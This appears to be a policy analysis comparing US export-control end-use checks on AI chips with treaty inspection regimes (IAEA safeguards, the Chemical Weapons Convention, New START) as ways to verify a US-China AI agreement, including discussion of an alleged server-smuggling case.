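The United States and China have not yet agreed on any limits on AI that inspectors could check. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' statements provide for an exchange of views but not for limits or inspections. The next exchange was due in November.

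The two governments use different names for the subject. China calls it the AI dialogue, but the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because a recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in American rules. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the American usage is much broader. The Bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access even describes programs that recommend products to online shoppers as "SI tools". China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it has kept its own. An agreement would have to define the systems it covers, whichever term it used.

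Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to set up a way of reporting incidents, but not comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Such a channel relies on governments to report on themselves, so it doesn't require inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

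The talks moved a little further in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump spoke in favor of at least minimal safeguards but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

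Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As long as that is American policy, a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centers looks unlikely. Export checks don't require the United States to admit inspectors, which may make them more tempting as a substitute but also means they would provide no assurance about the United States itself.

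### What would the parties have to prove?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND that has not yet gone through formal peer review, divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that each model came from the training process the company described and has the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. For undeclared computing, they have to confirm that known data centers aren't doing unreported work and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

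The paper is about large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of AI chips running for several months. For an agreement that capped training and banned some uses, each state would have to show:

- how many advanced chips it has and where they are
- that it has no large undeclared data center
- that no training run exceeded the cap
- that nobody used the chips for a banned purpose.

Baker and colleagues identify six ways of getting this evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, national intelligence, and interviews with staff. Officers on end-use checks ask staff questions, which is a limited version of the interviews, but walking through a data center counting machines isn't on the list. The paper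 concludes that the methods based on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. Violators could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. This seems plausible for an inspector who can return without notice, copy the logs and question the engineers separately, but much less so for an officer doing an end-use check with half a day and a list of serial numbers. Their argument supports inspections in general, but it doesn't show that end-use checks provide enough access to replace the missing tools.

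### How many chips are there, and where?

End-use checks are best suited to this requirement, and a visit could partly confirm that it is being met. If the chip count and serial numbers match, the parties learn something useful about that site.

The parties would still be far from knowing the national total of AI chips. Suppose two data centers each report 2,000 servers. An officer who visits one in March and the other in June might count the same 2,000 servers twice if the owner moved them between visits. Recording every serial number would expose this, as long as the numbers are genuine and the officer has time to read them all. Otherwise, the parties would need visits to both sites on the same day.

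A total also has to include chips that never appeared in American export records. The checks take place abroad, so they leave out every chip in the United States, which presumably has more than any other party. They also leave out chips that China designs and makes for itself.

The Bureau claims some authority over Chinese chips, presumably under the foreign direct product rule. In May 2025 it issued guidance that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the guidance would be little help in an inspection. A Chinese factory that sells Ascend chips to a Chinese data center doesn't file an American export record, so even if China allowed the visit, an officer would have nothing to compare the chips with.

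If a country had 500,000 American chips and an unknown number of its own, the Bureau could verify every one of the 500,000 and still not know the total.

### Was an inspection deceived in the Liaw case?

Even a simple count can be wrong if the company is trying to deceive the officer. In *United States v. Liaw*, the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that people prepared fake servers to show American inspectors.

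The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The indictment became public in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's announcement that month, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that it sent many of them on to China.

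The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, so it may overstate how much reached China. The Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no figure for the whole period.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

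In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in this case and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that Sun and another broker later set up some of the same replicas, complete with serial numbers, for a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes dates these preparations to December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection.

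It is unclear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce Department's inspectors. Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that they served "to fool" the department. The Department of Justice alleges only an "attempt to pass" the inspection, and doesn't give the result. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and the evidence there may settle the question.

If the replicas did fool the inspectors, the buyer could have received a favorable rating for servers that were in another country. Reading a serial number confirms only that the label is there. An officer could learn more by having the company switch a server on and run a short test, but nobody could do that for 2,000 servers in an afternoon.

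Even if the inspectors weren't fooled, they arrived about seven months after the April and May shipments. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, then $510 million would buy 1,275 servers, or about 10,000 chips. That many chips could do a lot of training in seven months. The inspection might have been good enough to support a prosecution but far too late for the parties to an AI agreement.

The allegations also raise doubts about the exporter's records that officers bring with them. One defendant sat on the exporter's board, and prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives created false documents to get the exporter's internal approval for the sales. Super Micro's chief executive has argued that these individuals deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Even if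 he is right, an exporter can't give officers reliable information about a buyer when its own staff are helping the buyer lie.

The case is better evidence for the value of criminal investigation than for the value of end-use checks. The Bureau's agents did help lead the investigation that produced the charges, but the evidence prosecutors describe includes encrypted messages and surveillance video, which an officer wouldn't normally see on a site visit.

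### Could a visit rule out an undeclared data center?

An officer with permission to visit a particular warehouse could confirm a suspicion about it, but would learn almost nothing about data centers elsewhere. Even visiting every declared site would not rule out undeclared ones.

If an officer finds that servers are missing from a declared site, the parties can start looking for them. EconoTimes reports that an indictment in Taiwan alleges that 74 of 130 servers with advanced chips entered China. An officer who visited the declared buyer might have discovered that the 74 were gone, but not where in China they were running.

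In principle, the parties could use these clues to account for every chip. They would subtract the chips that inspectors had located from the total that manufacturers had made, and treat the rest as potentially hidden. But the account would have to be almost complete. Suppose manufacturers have made one million advanced chips and inspectors have located 99 percent of them. The other 10,000 may be broken, in storage or missing from a spreadsheet, but they would be enough for a hidden data center of the size that concerns Baker and colleagues. To rule out a hidden group of 2,000 chips, inspectors would have to locate 99.8 percent.

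The end-use check system isn't designed to verify an AI agreement. It samples transactions, and a sample can show that most chips are in the right place without accounting for the last 1 percent. The system also relies on declared addresses. In a Los Angeles case mentioned by EconoTimes, shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that appeared valid when they left the United States. Prosecutors said those destinations did not require licenses at the time.

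Host governments could help by collecting their own data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shares those figures, American officials could check them against export records for discrepancies without visiting the data centers. This would work best against a company that is careless or lies to only one government. A company that never registers its data center wouldn't appear in the figures.

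To find a completely hidden data center, the parties would have to rely mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, with some help from satellite images. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective either would be. An end-use check would be useful once somebody had an address.

### Could a visit detect a training run above the limit?

A visit can't show how large a past training run was, but it can sometimes show that a data center was too small to have exceeded the limit. The number of operations a data center performs can't be greater than:

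number of chips × peak operations per second for each chip × running time in seconds

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Suppose an agreement capped any single training run at 10^26 operations. The table shows how long a data center would take to reach the cap. The last column assumes that the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, since they spend part of a training run waiting for data.

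| H100 chips | Time to reach the cap at peak speed | Time at 40 percent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.2 years | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 29 days |

If an officer confirms that a data center has had no more than 750 of these chips all year, that shows it couldn't have broken the cap on its own in that time. At a data center with 100,000 chips, where a check matters more, the officer learns only that the site could have broken the cap in about a month.

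The calculation also depends on the data center working alone. Several small data centers can share one training run over a network, and an officer visiting one can't see the chips in the others. Faster chips would shorten all the times in the table.

The machines look the same after an illegal training run. The officer could ask for the logs, but the company controls them and could edit them. Electricity bills would be harder to fake and could show that the chips had been busy. But a company could also keep its chips busy all month by answering questions from millions of chatbot users, without training anything.

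The methods that Baker and colleagues propose involve much more than a visit. For example, inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run on secure computers to see whether they got the same result. They could then use power measurements to check whether the declared jobs accounted for everything the chips had done. A company that declared 60 days of permitted work on chips that had been busy for 90 would have to explain the other 30. These methods would require sensors installed from the start, a detailed record of the training and a way to protect the company's code. An officer who arrives six months later can't reconstruct the power measurements or the training record from the servers.

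The officer can still help by confirming which chips are in the building. If a company declares 10,000 chips but has 12,000, it can do undeclared training on the other 2,000 while its measurements for the declared chips stay consistent. Verifying a training limit therefore requires a chip count, though the count is far from sufficient.

### Could a visit detect a banned use?

Visits are weakest at detecting a banned use. A chip can run a medical research program in the morning and a weapons simulation in the afternoon, and it looks the same during both. The officer can read contracts and ask customers what they do, which may catch a company with a careless cover story but won't catch one whose paperwork is in order.

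This problem is partly about scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but running the finished model for a particular task may take far fewer. Inspectors who concentrate on large data centers could therefore miss a banned use on a few servers in an ordinary office or military base. Research on verification has also focused more on training than on deployment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, concentrated on detecting unauthorized development and left unauthorized deployment to future work. Baker and colleagues cover deployment, but only at a large scale.

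A check on AI chips would not help verify the understanding that Bessent described in November, that humans are always involved in military decisions made using AI. Inspectors would have to know how commanders make those decisions and what software they use. A Commerce Department officer who counts servers in a commercial data center would learn neither, and no army is likely to let such an officer into its command posts.

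Rules about who may use advanced chips are generally easier to investigate than rules about what the chips may compute, because customers leave a record of contracts and payments. If an agreement prohibited a named company from using the chips at all, an officer who found that company's staff running a server room would have good evidence of a violation.

### What evidence does the remote access rule require?

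The Bureau's November 2026 rule is mostly about who uses the chips, so it gives some idea of how an export agency would enforce limits on the use of computing power.

The rule's threshold for serving companies from China and other embargoed countries is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running at peak speed for a year, these would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the hypothetical cap used above.

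Northgate, the invented data center company with 100 servers, would be very close to the threshold. If each server has eight H100s, Northgate has 800 chips. It could rent 90 servers to a Chinese company and stay just below the threshold, but renting 95 would put it over. The conditions on Northgate's own license might forbid either rental. An officer who found all 100 servers in the right place would not know whether Northgate was renting out 90 or 95 of them.

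To check compliance, the officer would need at least three kinds of records. The first is a list of customers and their owners, because a company in Singapore may have a parent in China. The second is a record of how much computing power each customer could use and when. The third is information about connections to other sites, because the threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites that operate as a single pool of computing power.

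Even an accurate customer list may not be enough. The rule also covers a data center whose non-Chinese customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Northgate might know its customer in Singapore well without knowing who that customer's clients are.

The Bureau has put most of the work of collecting this evidence on companies. An exporter has to find out how the data center checks its customers and be able to show the Bureau what it learned. According to Holland & Knight, if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must assume that the restriction applies. The National Law Review instead interprets missing information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Under either reading, a data center that refuses to answer questions might not get its chips.

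The rule is weaker for chips that are already installed. A data center that was providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it continues without one, it may face future export restrictions. Imposing them depends on someone noticing that the service has continued, and the data center itself is most likely to know that.

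The Bureau also claims that an older rule already restricted chips for data centers where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about these earlier arrangements "contestable", no doubt partly because they conflict with the Bureau's earlier advice on rented computing power. The Bureau gave that advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Proving that a customer had more than half of the computing power in 2024 would require usage records from that year, which the data center may not have kept.

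One exception would be especially hard to verify. Data centers don't need a license for chips that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or advertisements that people see online. The data centers have to file a report with the Bureau, and the software must be "exclusively used" for that purpose. A Chinese shopping company could run recommendations on 5,000 chips during the day and train a large language model on them at night. Its name, its contract and the number of chips would stay the same, so the officer would have to know what the chips were computing, which is also why a training limit is so hard to verify.

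The rule also covers only some of the users that an AI agreement would need to cover. If an American company rented 100,000 chips in a foreign data center to train a very large model for itself, the rule would not apply, because it depends on a connection to China or another embargoed country. A cap on training would have to apply to that company too. The Bureau could write a rule that covered every customer, but it would still have to find out how large each training run was, and the ownership records it now requires don't contain that information.

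## What do treaty inspectors have that the Bureau's officers lack?

Treaty inspectors can announce a visit because the host government has already agreed to inspections, whereas the Bureau's officers have to request one. Treaties also usually set out a procedure to follow if the government keeps inspectors out.

Nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, a US-Russian nuclear weapons treaty that expired in February 2026, all depend on promises like this. Governments have broken such promises under all three.

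### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept these checks, called safeguards. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms.

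The state first reports all the nuclear material it has in peaceful use, then reports the changes. For each plant or storage area, the inspectors can work out:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − stock found at the final count

The same calculation would work for chips. Suppose a data center starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends 500 away. It should then have 11,500. If inspectors find only 11,380, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 120. An officer on an end-use check can't do this calculation, because the paperwork covers only one shipment, not everything the company has bought or sold.

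IAEA inspectors can examine the plant's records, make their own measurements and get samples. If the state has agreed in the detailed arrangements, they can also install cameras and seal containers. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened the container since the last visit. Seals and cameras therefore cover the months between inspections, while a favorable end-use check gives the Bureau evidence only about the day of the visit.

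The inspectors give a week's notice at most plants and 24 hours at the most sensitive ones. They can make some routine inspections without notice. The state can send officials along, as many governments do on end-use checks, but the officials may not delay the inspectors.

On a routine inspection, treaty inspectors can enter only the parts of the plant listed in the arrangements with the state. Their time is also limited. The maximum each year is about two months of one inspector's work for a large reactor, and at least a year and a half of one inspector's work for a large plant that handles plutonium. Actual inspections can take much less time, but the allowance is still far more than the half day a Bureau officer may get in a Chinese factory.

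The original system had a serious gap because it concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a complex they had regularly visited. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to sign. According to an IAEA booklet, its main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

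A state that adopts an Additional Protocol has to declare much more, including nuclear activities that don't involve nuclear material. Inspectors also get wider access and can ask to visit "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" with 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Certain inspections at declared nuclear facilities require only two hours' notice.

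Nuclear treaty inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust at the sites they visit and send the samples to a laboratory, where tiny particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that stopped years earlier. Training an AI model leaves no such residue, so an AI inspectorate with the same access rights would still learn less from a surprise visit.

The IAEA reports its results to the inspected state. It can give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors, but only as much as its work requires, and it may not pass the information to other governments. Iran's safeguards agreement, signed in the 1970s, includes the same restriction. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore see the IAEA's conclusions about a country but not the evidence in the agency's files.

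### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has enforced a worldwide ban on chemical weapons since 1997. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that work with certain chemicals. In Britain, for example, the government submits detailed declarations about such plants every year, according to inspection guidance from its energy department, DESNZ. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations.

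By August 2025 the inspectors had made 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 industry inspections, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. That is about 300 a year, or roughly a sixth as many as the end-use checks the Bureau made in fiscal year 2025. The visits aren't really comparable, since some OPCW teams stayed for long periods to watch weapons being destroyed, but the Bureau clearly isn't at a disadvantage in the number of visits.

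OPCW inspectors have a list of industrial sites declared by member states, but the Bureau has no such list of the places that hold controlled American goods. The list lets the OPCW calculate what share of the sites it has inspected. By June 2014, its inspectors had visited a little over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared sites, according to a fact sheet from the American Chemical Society, which left more than half uninspected after 17 years.

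Routine inspections cover declared sites. If a member suspects that another is breaking the ban somewhere else, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place under the other state's control. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rules, and the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the detailed timetable.

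The accusing state identifies the site and gives the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and the inspection team can't include citizens of either state. The inspected state must then let the team in.

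| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council's last chance to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the team lands | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after the team lands | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after the team lands | The team reaches the edge of the site |
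| 108 hours after the team lands | The team gets access inside |

A treaty inspection team could be inside the site about five days after the state learns of the visit, even if the state uses all the time it has. The Bureau allows a government 60 days for an end-use check.

Five days is still long enough to remove or destroy evidence in a data center. The inspection team watches the exits for trucks carrying away chemicals or equipment, but it has no right to search people or their private cars as they leave. An engineer could walk out with a trained model on a hard drive, or delete the training logs without leaving the building. An AI agreement would need either a shorter deadline or records that the company can't alter in the meantime.

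### Managed access

Inspectors in a chemical plant may see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Under managed access, the inspected state can hide these as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't hiding a violation. Under the annex, the state can, for example, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit laboratory tests to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If inspectors are suspicious of a covered machine, the state might lift part of the cover.

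A procedure like this might have helped at Northgate, the invented data center company whose customer kept 12 servers in a locked cage. The customer could have covered its own labels and screens, left the serial numbers visible, and let the agents choose which machines to examine. In an end-use check, the officers have to negotiate these terms on the spot, and the company can end the discussion by asking them to leave.

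But not all of these examples would work well for AI. Logging off a computer hides very little from an inspector looking for nerve agent, but it may hide most of the evidence from one trying to find out what the computer has been calculating. Negotiators would have to decide which logs and measurements the inspectors could see, and that would probably be harder than deciding which filing cabinets could be locked.

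### New START

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, under agreed counting rules. The two sides kept a database of the weapons and sites that the treaty covered and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Between updates, they notified each other of changes, such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year.

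Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were to sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

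Inspectors had the right to choose which missile to inspect, so even a small number of inspections had a fair chance of finding a violation. Suppose one missile in ten carried an extra warhead. If inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year, they would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the illegal ones (1 − 0.9^10). The host couldn't prevent this by preparing one compliant missile for them to see.

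Russia also had only 35 sites to inspect, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count, so the Americans could visit about half of them in a year. An AI agreement limited to very large data centers might have a similarly manageable number of sites, but one that covered every office with a few servers would not.

### The three regimes and the end-use checks

| | Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START, while inspections ran | End-use checks |
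|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All nuclear material in peaceful use, plus related activities | Chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and certain civilian plants | A database of strategic weapons and sites, updated every six months | None from the state; company paperwork for one transaction |
| Sites open to inspection | Declared sites and other places the IAEA specifies | Declared sites, or any place in a challenge inspection | Listed bases and other facilities | Wherever the company and its government allow |
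| Notice | Usually between 24 hours and a week; two hours or none for some visits | At least 12 hours for a challenge inspection | Short notice | No fixed period; the government has 60 days to make a check possible |
| Tools | Records, measurements, samples, seals and cameras | Records, samples, instruments and monitoring of exits | Counting warheads on a missile the inspectors choose | Counting, serial numbers, photographs, records and questions |
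| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Managed access | Covers over the warheads | No agreed procedure |
| Who receives the findings | The inspected state and the IAEA's Board | All members, after a challenge inspection | The other party | The Bureau |
| What follows a refusal | The Board can demand action and report the state to the UN Security Council | The Council can act against the state | The state is in breach, and the other party can respond | The company may go on the Unverified List, then the Entity List |

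The inspectors' tools are the easiest part for the Bureau to copy. It could buy seals and cameras and make their use a condition of export licenses. The promises governments make in treaties are much harder to replace.

### Which differences matter most?

A treaty state gives its main consent once, when it joins, but it can still make inspections difficult. The IAEA needs the state's approval for each inspector it assigns there, although the Board can step in if the state keeps rejecting people. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give OPCW inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. By May 2025, only 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised such visas or did not require visas, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members must also name the airports or other entry points that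 a team should use, and 51 had not yet done so.

With that many gaps, a challenge inspection could easily start late. But a member that denies an OPCW inspector a visa breaks a promise to the other members, while a government can deny one to a Bureau officer simply by deciding who may enter the country, as the United States does every day.

After a blocked end-use check, the Bureau can penalize the company, even if the company wanted the visit. Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board instead deals with the government, and can tell it to take urgent action. If the IAEA can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that anyone diverted the material. This matters because a state with something to hide will usually try to keep inspectors from getting that proof.

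The Bureau's officers report the findings of an end-use check to Washington. If the United States told the other parties to an AI agreement that a Malaysian data center had passed, those parties would have to trust both the officer's work and the American government's account of it. They might have good reason not to. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The American government had claimed the opposite, and the IAEA turned out to be right. Its report didn't prevent the invasion, but it gave other governments an independent source when they decided whether to support it.

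After a challenge inspection, every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention would get the final report, including the inspectors' opinion of how well the inspected state had cooperated. A government that covered much of its equipment and repeatedly disputed access would have to defend this to all the other members.

Treaty inspection is also usually reciprocal. Under New START, the United States and Russia each carried out all 18 of their permitted inspections in the first year. The United States declared its own chemical weapons, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the country had destroyed the last of them. End-use checks give Washington information about foreign buyers without giving other states any about data centers in the United States. China could admit every officer the Bureau sent and still not know whether an American company was training a forbidden model at home.

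### How much inspection does the United States accept?

Even treaty inspection is only partly reciprocal. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily, and only on some of their facilities. The United States offers the IAEA a list of civilian sites, excluding those with direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that safeguards are supposed to catch a state that secretly makes a bomb, and these five already have bombs. The United States made its offer in the 1960s partly to answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

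The United States has also adopted the Additional Protocol, but with an exclusion for national security. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the letter recommending that the president send the protocol to the Senate, came with a further arrangement with the IAEA on how the protocol would apply. Under the federal law that Counsel Stack reproduces, inspectors can make a visit under the protocol only after the US government notifies the owner or whoever is in charge of the site in writing. The American law on chemical weapons inspections goes further by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception.

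An AI agreement with similar exemptions would leave a larger gap in inspections. The countries with the most advanced AI are the ones the others would most want to inspect, and a national security exemption could cover many of their largest data centers.

### North Korea, Iran and Russia

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The IAEA's samples soon suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Special inspections are for cases where routine visits aren't enough. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

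A deal with the United States kept some inspectors in the country, but North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty the next month. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the problem early enough for other states to act, but those states failed to stop North Korea.

Iran's case shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its declared sites. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant in Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel's attack prevented the visit, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

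The United States joined the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites that month. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to several sites the attacks had not affected, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on February 28, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had had no access to any other facility. The IAEA says it can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use.

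Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, has said that Iran won't let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). His position is understandable, since two countries have bombed the sites and the IAEA itself calls the situation unprecedented, and it isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything. But by then the IAEA had not been able to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. Other governments may have noticed that declared sites can become targets, which could make them reluctant to declare their most important data centers.

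New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of its data.

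The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, after 15 years. No inspections took place for almost six of those years. The two countries could still watch each other's missile bases by satellite, but satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile or what the chips in a data center are doing.

Reciprocity didn't prevent this breakdown and may have made it worse in one respect. Each side could respond to losing access or data by withholding its own, so both ended up knowing less. End-use checks avoid this problem because the Bureau doesn't offer other countries inspections in the United States that it could then withhold. But that also means it can offer only trade in return for access.

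### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's October 2025 background paper. The OPCW trains for one every year, and the training includes practicing with live nerve agents and setting up a mobile laboratory.

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention in the treaty's early years but never asked for an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed several Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

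Governments probably have several reasons to avoid requesting inspections. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intelligence method. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim innocence. The accused might also request an inspection in return.

The OPCW's director-general told the Executive Council that OPCW staff can't start any investigation by themselves, even after a credible allegation of chemical weapons use (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025)). States have preferred less confrontational missions, such as technical visits invited by the country where an attack took place. They have also published their own evidence. In November 2026 Britain praised a Ukrainian report on Russia's use of riot control agents and called for the OPCW to identify those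 responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but this is hard to know because a state that decided not to build a secret plant wouldn't announce it. No state has requested such an inspection in nearly thirty years, so a violator could reasonably guess that the risk is small. An AI agreement that relied on one government to accuse another might have the same problem, whereas inspectors who choose some sites at random can act without an accusation.

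### What was the legal right worth when access failed?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all the declared weapons had been destroyed. But it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined.

Still, the declaration gave the inspectors specific claims to test. They kept a list of 26 unresolved problems with it, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. When the Assad government fell in December 2024, its successor inherited the same obligations and chose to cooperate, so the OPCW could return without negotiating a new treaty.

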